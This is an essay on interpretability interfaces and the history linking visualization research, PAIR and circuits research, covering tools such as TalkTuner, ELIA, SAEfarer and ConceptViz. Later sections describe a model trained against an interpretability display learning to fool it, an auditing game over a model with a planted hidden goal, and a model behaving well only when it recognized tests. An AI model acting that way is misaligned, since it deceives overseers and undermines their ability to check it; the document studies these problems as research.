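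A fluent explanation may be wrong, so ELIA splits each one into claims and checks them. It compares numerical claims with the data and uses the model that wrote the explanation to check more general ones. Between 86.8 and 100 percent of the claims passed, depending on the view.

The numerical checks are useful, but the others are less convincing. In one example, the checker approved the explanation's claim that early layers deal with the basic elements of the text, partly because it is a "well-established general principle". A model could therefore write a general textbook description of transformers and have it approved as a finding about this prompt.

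Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices got 95 percent right and the most experienced students 100 percent. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and infer that ELIA reduced the barrier to understanding. But nearly all the answers were correct, so the questions could hardly have revealed a difference. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. To show that the written explanations helped, the researchers would need to compare these students with others who saw the same charts without the explanations.

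The students found the main circuit graph overwhelming and the heatmaps confusing. They preferred a rotating three-dimensional plot of tasks, which received the highest possible median score for clarity. Like any projection, the plot can distort distances even when it looks clear.

### Stereotypes in the training conversations

TalkTuner's probes were trained on conversations with users that GPT-3.5 invented. If GPT-3.5 writes every poor user as someone who asks about discounts, a probe for low socioeconomic status may detect talk of discounts instead. According to Weaver, participants at a 2025 Harvard workshop worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.

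*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) gives this concern some indirect support. It examines conversations in which language models play the user. A classifier identified which of two datasets the simulated user had been trained on with 62.9 to 91.5 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Simulated conversations therefore carry traces of the simulator's training data, and a probe could learn those traces instead of the intended attribute. The support is indirect because these simulators were trained on real conversations, while TalkTuner's team only prompted existing models.

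Chen and colleagues can reply that the probes also worked on real people, with 78 percent accuracy after six turns, and that shifting the activations changed the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot itself relies on stereotypes, a probe should detect them. The man who kept getting dress suggestions needed to know what the chatbot assumed about him, even if the assumption was crude.

This defends the display well but the controls less well. The vector for low status might also encode being worried about money. Adding it might then make the chatbot leave out direct flights, even if a real person with a low income who never mentioned money would still hear about them. The Hawaii example proves that the chatbot can give a false answer when someone shifts its activations this way, but it doesn't show how often poorer users receive one. Researchers could find out by comparing the chatbot's answers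 to the same question about flights in real conversations with people of different incomes, without changing its activations. The workshop also proposed using real conversations to train the probes.

### How much a slider leaves out

The chatbot may represent more about its user than the four attributes TalkTuner displays, such as religion, health or mood, and nobody looking at the panel would know. Each percentage is the probe's confidence, although the panel presents it as the chatbot's. The controls also treat the attributes as independent, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Changing the user's education might also change their apparent income.

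In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) argues more broadly that dashboards and explanations add another layer of abstraction to a system that is already hard to understand, and that they tend to settle questions users should keep asking. Benabdallah proposes letting people follow a single token through a model's layers and write notes on how its representation changes, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts. The project is still at the design stage.

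Chen and colleagues defend imperfect displays by comparing them to early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. However, a chatbot's user may never discover that an estimate was wrong, whereas a driver with a bad gauge eventually runs out of fuel and learns not to trust it.

TalkTuner's controls are a better answer to Benabdallah because they let people test the display. The participant who found the missing two days in the Maldives was investigating the chatbot rather than accepting a finished explanation. Displaying more can also overwhelm people, as ELIA's fullest picture of the model's computation did. A sensible compromise would be to begin with a few estimates, state plainly that they are incomplete, and let users add their own attributes.

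Some people may not want to see a model's internals. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), a survey of interfaces built on activations, cites research in which lay users generally preferred signs of how confident a model was. Only two of the interfaces it covers, TalkTuner and the neural transparency displays, are for lay users, so there is little evidence yet about what they would choose after trying both confidence signs and views of a model's internals.

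### Liking a display and judging a model better

Most of the results above report what people said about a tool. Participants said they wanted to see TalkTuner's estimates again and found the MIT display helpful, but neither answer shows that they understood the chatbot better. The samples were also small, and TalkTuner's participants were highly educated.

Chen and colleagues designed the TalkTuner study to collect reactions and ideas, which requires long sessions with few people. Participants found kinds of bias that the researchers had not expected and that a questionnaire wouldn't have revealed. These findings are about the chatbot, so others can check them by repeating the conversations.

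Direct tests of what people learn have shown modest results. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts move activations from one prompt to another. They assigned 61 people to use either PatchLens or an existing educational tool called Transformer Explainer, and the comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive. PatchLens users reported less mental effort. They also more often wrote their own prompts, which is a good sign of engagement: 21 of 32 did so, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

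In the MIT study, Karny and colleagues asked people to predict their chatbot's traits before half of them saw the display. Afterwards, the researchers asked only how well people thought they could predict its behaviour. A more useful test would ask both groups to predict how the chatbot will respond to specific messages, such as a user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and then compare the predictions with its actual replies.

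## Did visualization research connect the two communities?

The same names recur on papers about explaining predictions and papers about circuits, but this overlap alone doesn't show that visualization researchers, and PAIR in particular, connected the two lines of research. Ideas must also have passed between them, and each should have taken up some of the other's aims or ways of testing a result. Author lists, acknowledgements and conference programmes provide some evidence on all of this, but they are much better evidence of who talked to whom than of what changed as a result.

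### Careers on both sides

Shan Carter has the longest record in both communities. With Daniel Smilkov and others, Carter made TensorFlow Playground, a small neural network that anyone can train in a web browser. The 2019 programme of VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for AI explainability, lists TensorFlow Playground as an example. At Google, Carter also advised on the design of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and led the work on activation atlases. Carter then co-wrote *Zoom In* at OpenAI and, from 2023, papers on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs at Anthropic.

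Adam Pearce is the most direct link between PAIR and circuits research. Pearce worked with Viégas and Wattenberg on the BERT illusion, and wrote an interactive article, *What Have Language Models Learned?*, that VISxAI (2024) offered as an example to contributors. By 2024 Pearce was co-writing Anthropic's research on sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Pearce, Kamath and other Anthropic researchers traced how attention heads come to attend to particular tokens.

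| Researcher | Explanation and visual analytics | Circuits and related work |
|---|---|---|
| Shan Carter | TensorFlow Playground; activation atlases, 2019 (Google) | *Zoom In*, 2020 (OpenAI); sparse autoencoders, 2023, and attribution graphs, 2025 (Anthropic) |
| Adam Pearce | BERT illusion, 2021 (Google) | Sparse autoencoders, 2024, and attribution graphs, 2025 (Anthropic) |
| Martin Wattenberg | TCAV, 2017, and the What-If Tool, 2019 (Google) | *Toy Models of Superposition* and Othello-GPT, 2022 (Harvard) |
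| Arvind Satyanarayan | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018 (Google) | – |
| Hendrik Strobelt | LSTMVis, 2016 (Harvard) | Switching off units in an image generator, 2018 |
| Sebastian Gehrmann | LSTMVis, 2016 (Harvard); Language Interpretability Tool, 2020 (Google) | – |
| Minsuk Kahng | ActiVis, 2017 (Facebook); Sequence Salience, 2024 (Google) | – |

Gehrmann and Kahng brought experience of academic visual analytics to PAIR's tools. Their careers connect visual analytics with explainable AI, but none of their papers in the table traces a circuit. The case for a connection with circuits therefore depends mainly on Carter, Pearce and Wattenberg.

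Wattenberg became involved in circuits research gradually. When Viégas and Wattenberg (2021) gave the keynote *Data Visualization and Designing AI*, the host introduced them as two of the top visualization researchers in the world. By 2025 Wattenberg was also writing about the agenda of circuits research, as a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research.

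PAIR deserves less credit for the earlier work than its founders' names might suggest. Olah, Satyanarayan and Carter worked at Google Brain, the larger group to which Wattenberg and Viégas also belonged. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they and their co-authors thank Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for a supportive environment at Google Brain. They also thank Wattenberg, his fellow visualization researcher Jeff Heer and several others for detailed feedback, but do not mention PAIR.

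Ian Johnson is a less obvious link. Johnson wrote the guide to misleading t-SNE maps with Wattenberg and Viégas in 2016. Two years later, Johnson built the diagram of neuron groups for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and, with Olah, coined the term "semantic dictionaries". Johnson thus helped to shape one of the main ways of displaying hidden layers after spending months on how maps of high-dimensional data go wrong.

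### Drafts and a keynote

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes who contributed what, which helps to show where visualization research came in. Many of the ideas began with Alexander Mordvintsev, who in 2015 built interfaces that combined pictures of neurons with activations and dimensionality reduction. ActiVis and LSTMVis both date from 2016, so neither can have been the source of those ideas. Olah generalized Mordvintsev's demonstrations in early 2017 and added attribution. Satyanarayan's interfaces, the grammar and the links to research on human-computer interaction came after that.

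Visualization research helped turn a set of demonstrations into a general method. This was a smaller contribution than the original idea of visualizing hidden layers, which came from elsewhere.

Wattenberg commented on drafts throughout the period. Anthropic's two papers on attribution graphs, published seven years after *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, thank him and dozens of other people for reading an early version. This shows a lasting working relationship, but not that he changed anything in the graphs.

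Visualization researchers held the first VISxAI workshop at IEEE VIS in Berlin in October 2018. They asked for "explainables", interactive articles that use visualization to explain how AI techniques work (VISxAI, *1st Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability*, 2018). Strobelt was one of the founders, with Adam Perer and Mennatallah El-Assady.

A year later, Chris Olah, by then at OpenAI, gave the workshop's keynote, which the VISxAI programme lists as "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks". Olah spoke on 21 October 2019, about five months before *Zoom In* appeared, so visualization researchers heard the central ideas of circuits research before most machine-learning researchers could read them. Olah's abstract also gave visualization a major role, beginning with moments in science when a new way of seeing led researchers to study things at a finer scale.

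The talk is good evidence of contact, but it brought ideas from circuits research to visualization. Contact also didn't guarantee that one community would use the other's work. Hohman and colleagues presented Summit at IEEE VIS the same year, and Anthropic's later papers on attribution graphs don't mention it.

The workshop has continued to bring the two groups together. In 2023, PAIR presented the interactive article *Do ML Models Memorize or Generalize?* there, according to an attendee's report, *Visualization for AI Explainability* (2023). The article explores models that at first do well only on their training examples, then suddenly improve on new ones after much more training. Circuits researchers have also studied this phenomenon closely. Strobelt and Hohman were among the session chairs at the eighth workshop on 2 November 2025, according to IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2025). The three founders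 discussed how visualization and machine learning had changed since 2018, and Wattenberg then gave the closing keynote (VISxAI).

### Sparse autoencoders in visual analytics

Since 2025, visualization researchers have adopted the sparse autoencoder, which circuits researchers had popularized, and built tools around it.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for finding out why a model misclassifies texts, in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They begin their account of earlier work with TCAV, a method that PAIR's founders helped develop. But they call a feature viewer that Anthropic researchers published in 2023 "particularly influential", and say it is the first tool they know of for ranking and exploring sparse-autoencoder features. Carter co-wrote the Anthropic paper.

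SAEfarer's main demonstration uses a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Its sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which exactly eight are active on any token. Nobody wants to read through 6,144 features, so the user chooses a kind of error, such as a technology article that the model labels "business". For each feature, the program takes all the articles that activate it and calculates the share with that error:

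score = (technology articles labelled "business" that activate the feature) / (all articles that activate the feature)

Suppose one feature is active in 200 articles, 50 of which have this error, and another is active in four articles, two of which have it. The scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so the rarer feature ranks higher, although its two articles with the error could easily be chance. SAEfarer also shows how often each feature is active, so a careful user can notice this.

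SAEfarer answers almost the same question as Susan, the engineer in the ActiVis example, had about what a model's errors have in common. Instead of the neurons and user-defined groups in ActiVis, it shows features found by another program, so it could reveal a pattern in the errors that the engineer hadn't thought to look for. It is probably the clearest case of a technique from circuits research being used for a practical purpose in explainable AI.

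*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept instead of an error. It covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. A language model has written a short description of each of the about 426,000 features. When a user enters a word such as "plant", ConceptViz compares it with the descriptions and suggests which layer to examine. It then shows that layer's features on a map, where the user can zoom from broad topics to single features.

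In one example, a user finds feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". ConceptViz plots sample texts by how strongly each activates the feature and how closely its meaning matches the description. If the description were right, texts that ranked high on one measure would rank high on the other. The user opens a text that activates the feature strongly but matches the description poorly, and finds that "plant" there means a factory, so the feature responds at least partly to the word itself.

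This chart is a good answer to the problem the BERT illusion exposed, because it directs the user to examples that contradict the label. The next step in the example is less convincing. The user strengthens the feature while the model continues a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden, and the model writes more about plants, but the garden already makes plants a likely topic. The user could have learned more by using a sentence about a factory and by strengthening unrelated features by the same amount for comparison.

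Concept Explorer, a zoomable feature map presented in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026), shows the danger of relying on descriptions. A language model described each of 36,864 features after reading the 16 passages that activated it most. The program then placed the features on the map by the similarity of these descriptions, not of the features themselves. Two features with quite different effects will be neighbours if their descriptions sound alike, and a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong place. The map in ConceptViz has the same weakness, although its chart lets the user catch some of the errors.

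Marcílio-Jr and Eler used their map to find a rare feature that responds to dashes and list markers, in a region full of punctuation features. A user who wasn't already thinking of dashes probably wouldn't have searched for it. This is a reasonable argument for a map, provided the user then checks the feature without relying on its position.

### Fairness, safety and a model that looks good

PAIR's founding announcement was about engineers, experts such as doctors, and everyday users. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also wanted to help people keep control of AI systems that might behave badly in ways nobody could see. They thank Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, among others, for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. Both were at OpenAI at the time, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

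In training from human feedback, a method Amodei and Christiano had helped to develop, people judge a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that people can only correct faults they notice. A model might discriminate so subtly that no single decision looks wrong, or decide in a way whose bad consequences never occur during training. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggest also letting people judge how the model reaches its decisions, using an interface that shows its hidden layers, so that training could favour right decisions made for the right reasons.

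They also warn that if training rewards a model for looking good in the interface, the model may learn to fool the interface's users.

An example shows how this could happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a lender's model has two hidden neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and lowers an applicant's score by a₁ + a₂. At first, a₁ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and a₂ is always 0. The interface displays only a₁, so an overseer sees the bias and penalizes the model whenever a₁ is above zero. Training could remove the bias, but it could also reduce a₁ to 0 for everyone and raise a₂ to 1 for women. The model would then avoid the penalty and look fair in the display, although women would still lose as many points as before.

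The same could happen with a dashboard such as TalkTuner if a company trained its chatbot to keep the displayed estimates neutral. Better training would make this problem worse, unlike the problem of accidentally misleading pictures.

This article's concern with oversight seems to have come from safety researchers rather than PAIR, but their aims overlap. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues use discrimination as an example and end by hoping for AI systems that are "fair, safe, and aligned". Fairness was also the main subject of PAIR's What-If Tool. The groups differed more over who should check AI systems. PAIR wanted to equip many kinds of people to do it, while circuits researchers have mostly built tools for one another.

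### User studies and interventions

Although people moved between the two communities, each adopted little of the other's research standards. Circuits researchers run only slightly more user studies than they used to, and visualization researchers do only slightly more interventions.

There has been more progress on interventions. LSTMVis could not confirm a hypothesis, according to its 2016 paper, so its designers did their checking outside the tool. ConceptViz has a panel for changing a feature and comparing the resulting texts. Li, Wen and colleagues justify the panel by arguing that a correlation between a feature and a concept does not establish causation, an argument that would also fit in a paper on circuits. Neuronpedia added interventions to its viewer for attribution graphs in August 2025, according to *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025). But neither SAEfarer nor Concept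 Explorer, as described, lets the user change a feature, so a user can learn that a feature accompanies an error but not that it causes the error.

The evaluations of these tools have the weaknesses that Subramonyam and Hullman found in earlier ones. Li, Wen and colleagues tested ConceptViz with twelve students, all of whom had worked with language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. The students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, but the researchers don't report how many found a suitable feature. Concept Explorer has no user study.

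Kerrigan and colleagues had only five participants, all doctoral students in related fields, but learned more by asking them what went wrong. Some participants doubted that the sparse autoencoder was good enough to be worth exploring. They also wanted to see whole articles instead of short excerpts. When a user copied an excerpt into the box for testing a feature, the activations might not match those on the screen, because text missing from the excerpt had influenced the original activations.

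On the other side, user research remains rare. For *Visualizing Interpretability*, Davis (2025) surveyed and interviewed practitioners about their tools. They had to combine separate programs, which gave them too little help in attributing outputs to neurons. Davis then built a prototype to address this. The project is modest and was posted on a web forum, but it follows visualization research's usual practice of studying users before building anything.

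Safety research has produced a more demanding test. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Because the right answer was known, the exercise measured whether people could discover something true about the model, not just whether they liked their tools. ActiVis and LSTMVis never had a similar test, in which engineers would look for planted faults. Visualization researchers could already adopt this design, and it would be more useful to them than another set of ratings.

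### Older roots

Circuits research also has origins unrelated to visual analytics. In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka published Google's DeepDream images, which they made by exaggerating whatever a network detected in a picture. Other machine-learning researchers had been optimizing images to activate neurons since at least 2009. The experiments on curve detectors resemble those that neuroscientists perform on cells in the visual system, and *Zoom In* takes its model of scientific progress from biology.

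The idea of a network as readable code is also Olah's own, or at least predates PAIR. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to a comparison Olah made in 2015 between neural networks and functional programming.

This rules out any claim that PAIR or visual analytics gave rise to circuits research, but it doesn't rule out a later connection. Most of the evidence above concerns exchanges that began once both lines of research were under way.

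A harder objection is that Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to keep circuits research apart from the best-known technique in explainable AI. In 2020, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has confirmed more than once that he meant the new term to distinguish circuits research from that work. If so, the founder of circuits research was distancing it from explainable AI's best-known technique while visualization research was supposedly connecting the two communities.

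But the separation did not last. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that gradient-based attribution, the explainable AI method behind many saliency maps, has since returned as an ordinary tool of mechanistic interpretability. Olah had never entirely abandoned it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* objects only to attributing decisions to pixels, and applies the same calculation to hidden neurons instead.

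### Two communities that studied language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe offer the most detailed argument that researchers can work on nearly the same problem for years without exchanging much. They describe two communities that studied the insides of language models. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. By 2016 its members were publishing studies of what networks represent, and in 2018 they held their first dedicated workshop. The other began with the circuits work on images and moved to language in 2021, attracting many newcomers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

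The newcomers' methods largely continued the work of the older community of NLP researchers. But until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only meetings, where the NLP researchers didn't see them. The NLP researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing old techniques. For example, one popular guide credited activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

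If two groups studying the same models could invent the same technique independently, then a similarity between a PAIR tool and a later Anthropic tool is weak evidence of influence without a citation or some other record.

Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a different division from the one between explainable AI and circuits. Both of the communities they discuss examined models' internals, and visualization researchers are not a party to the dispute. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the BERT illusion paper, by Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, beside *Zoom In* as evidence that neurons can respond to several concepts. On that question at least, work by researchers connected to PAIR became part of a literature that both communities used.

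Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic," and whether PAIR's research counts as mechanistic depends on which meaning one chooses.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | What it includes | Example from PAIR's founders and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Changing the board in Othello-GPT |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Mapping word senses in BERT |
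| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | *Toy Models of Superposition*, with Anthropic |
| Broad cultural | All research on AI interpretability | The What-If Tool |

The broadest meaning makes the connection true by definition, because it puts all of this work in the same category. The narrow technical meaning excludes most of PAIR's own tools, as well as activation atlases, which describe a layer without testing what causes what.

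Explainable AI is also made up of several communities. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), an analysis of papers collected up to the end of 2022, describes sizeable groups in many fields that seldom interact or publish in the same places. Citation habits also differ significantly between fields. Someone who connected circuits research with visual analytics would therefore not have connected it with, for example, the lawyers and philosophers who write about a right to explanation, so it would be an overstatement to say that anyone connected explainable AI as a whole with circuits.

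Saphra and Wiegreffe see the language-model communities converging. NLP researchers have begun to call their own work mechanistic, partly because the label attracts students and funding. Organizers of mechanistic interpretability meetings invite speakers from the older field, and newcomers increasingly submit to academic conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the convergence to money, enthusiasm and shared subject matter. Visualization may have helped, but nothing in their account suggests it was necessary.

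### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change that brings circuits researchers closer to explainable AI by another route. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that they have stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with progress, including their own, and thought that much more capable models now let them study dangerous behaviour directly. They now choose a problem that matters for safety and measure success on a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal.

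Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods.

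The winning method closely resembles the concept vector, since both use contrasting examples to find a direction for something a person has already named. But Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors partly to the experiments on word vectors that preceded TCAV, so the resemblance doesn't prove that PAIR influenced the method.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is also relevant to the new visual-analytics tools. Nanda, Smith and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely these models reconstructed activations, and now think those measures were weak evidence of usefulness. They had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers generally didn't. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still recommends them for discovering things nobody thought to look for. This is also the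 best argument for SAEfarer and Concept Explorer, and visualization researchers make much the same argument for exploration in general.

A leading team's move away from reverse engineering doesn't necessarily mean that visualization research connected explainable AI to a disappearing programme. The team describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several and doesn't ask others to stop. Anthropic's researchers have also kept working on mechanisms since the announcement, and in 2026 they presented HeadVis, the tool for studying attention heads.

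Nanda, Smith and colleagues give reasons for their change that have nothing to do with visualization, which is more damaging to the case that it connected the two communities. They began judging their work by its usefulness, as explainable AI has always done, because models had changed and earlier methods had disappointed them. The results must be useful to safety researchers, and a loan applicant or a harbour official would get no more from the new programme than from the old one.

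*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new standard, arguing that studying internals takes more resources than using methods that ignore them, so when researchers compare the two, work survives because it wins the comparison rather than because it produces understanding. Nanda, Smith and colleagues partly answer this by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal, or predicting the smallest prompt change that will stop a model from acting deceptively and then testing the prediction. PAIR built the Language Interpretability Tool for edits of this kind, though nothing in the reasoning of Nanda, Smith and colleagues suggests that they got the idea from it.
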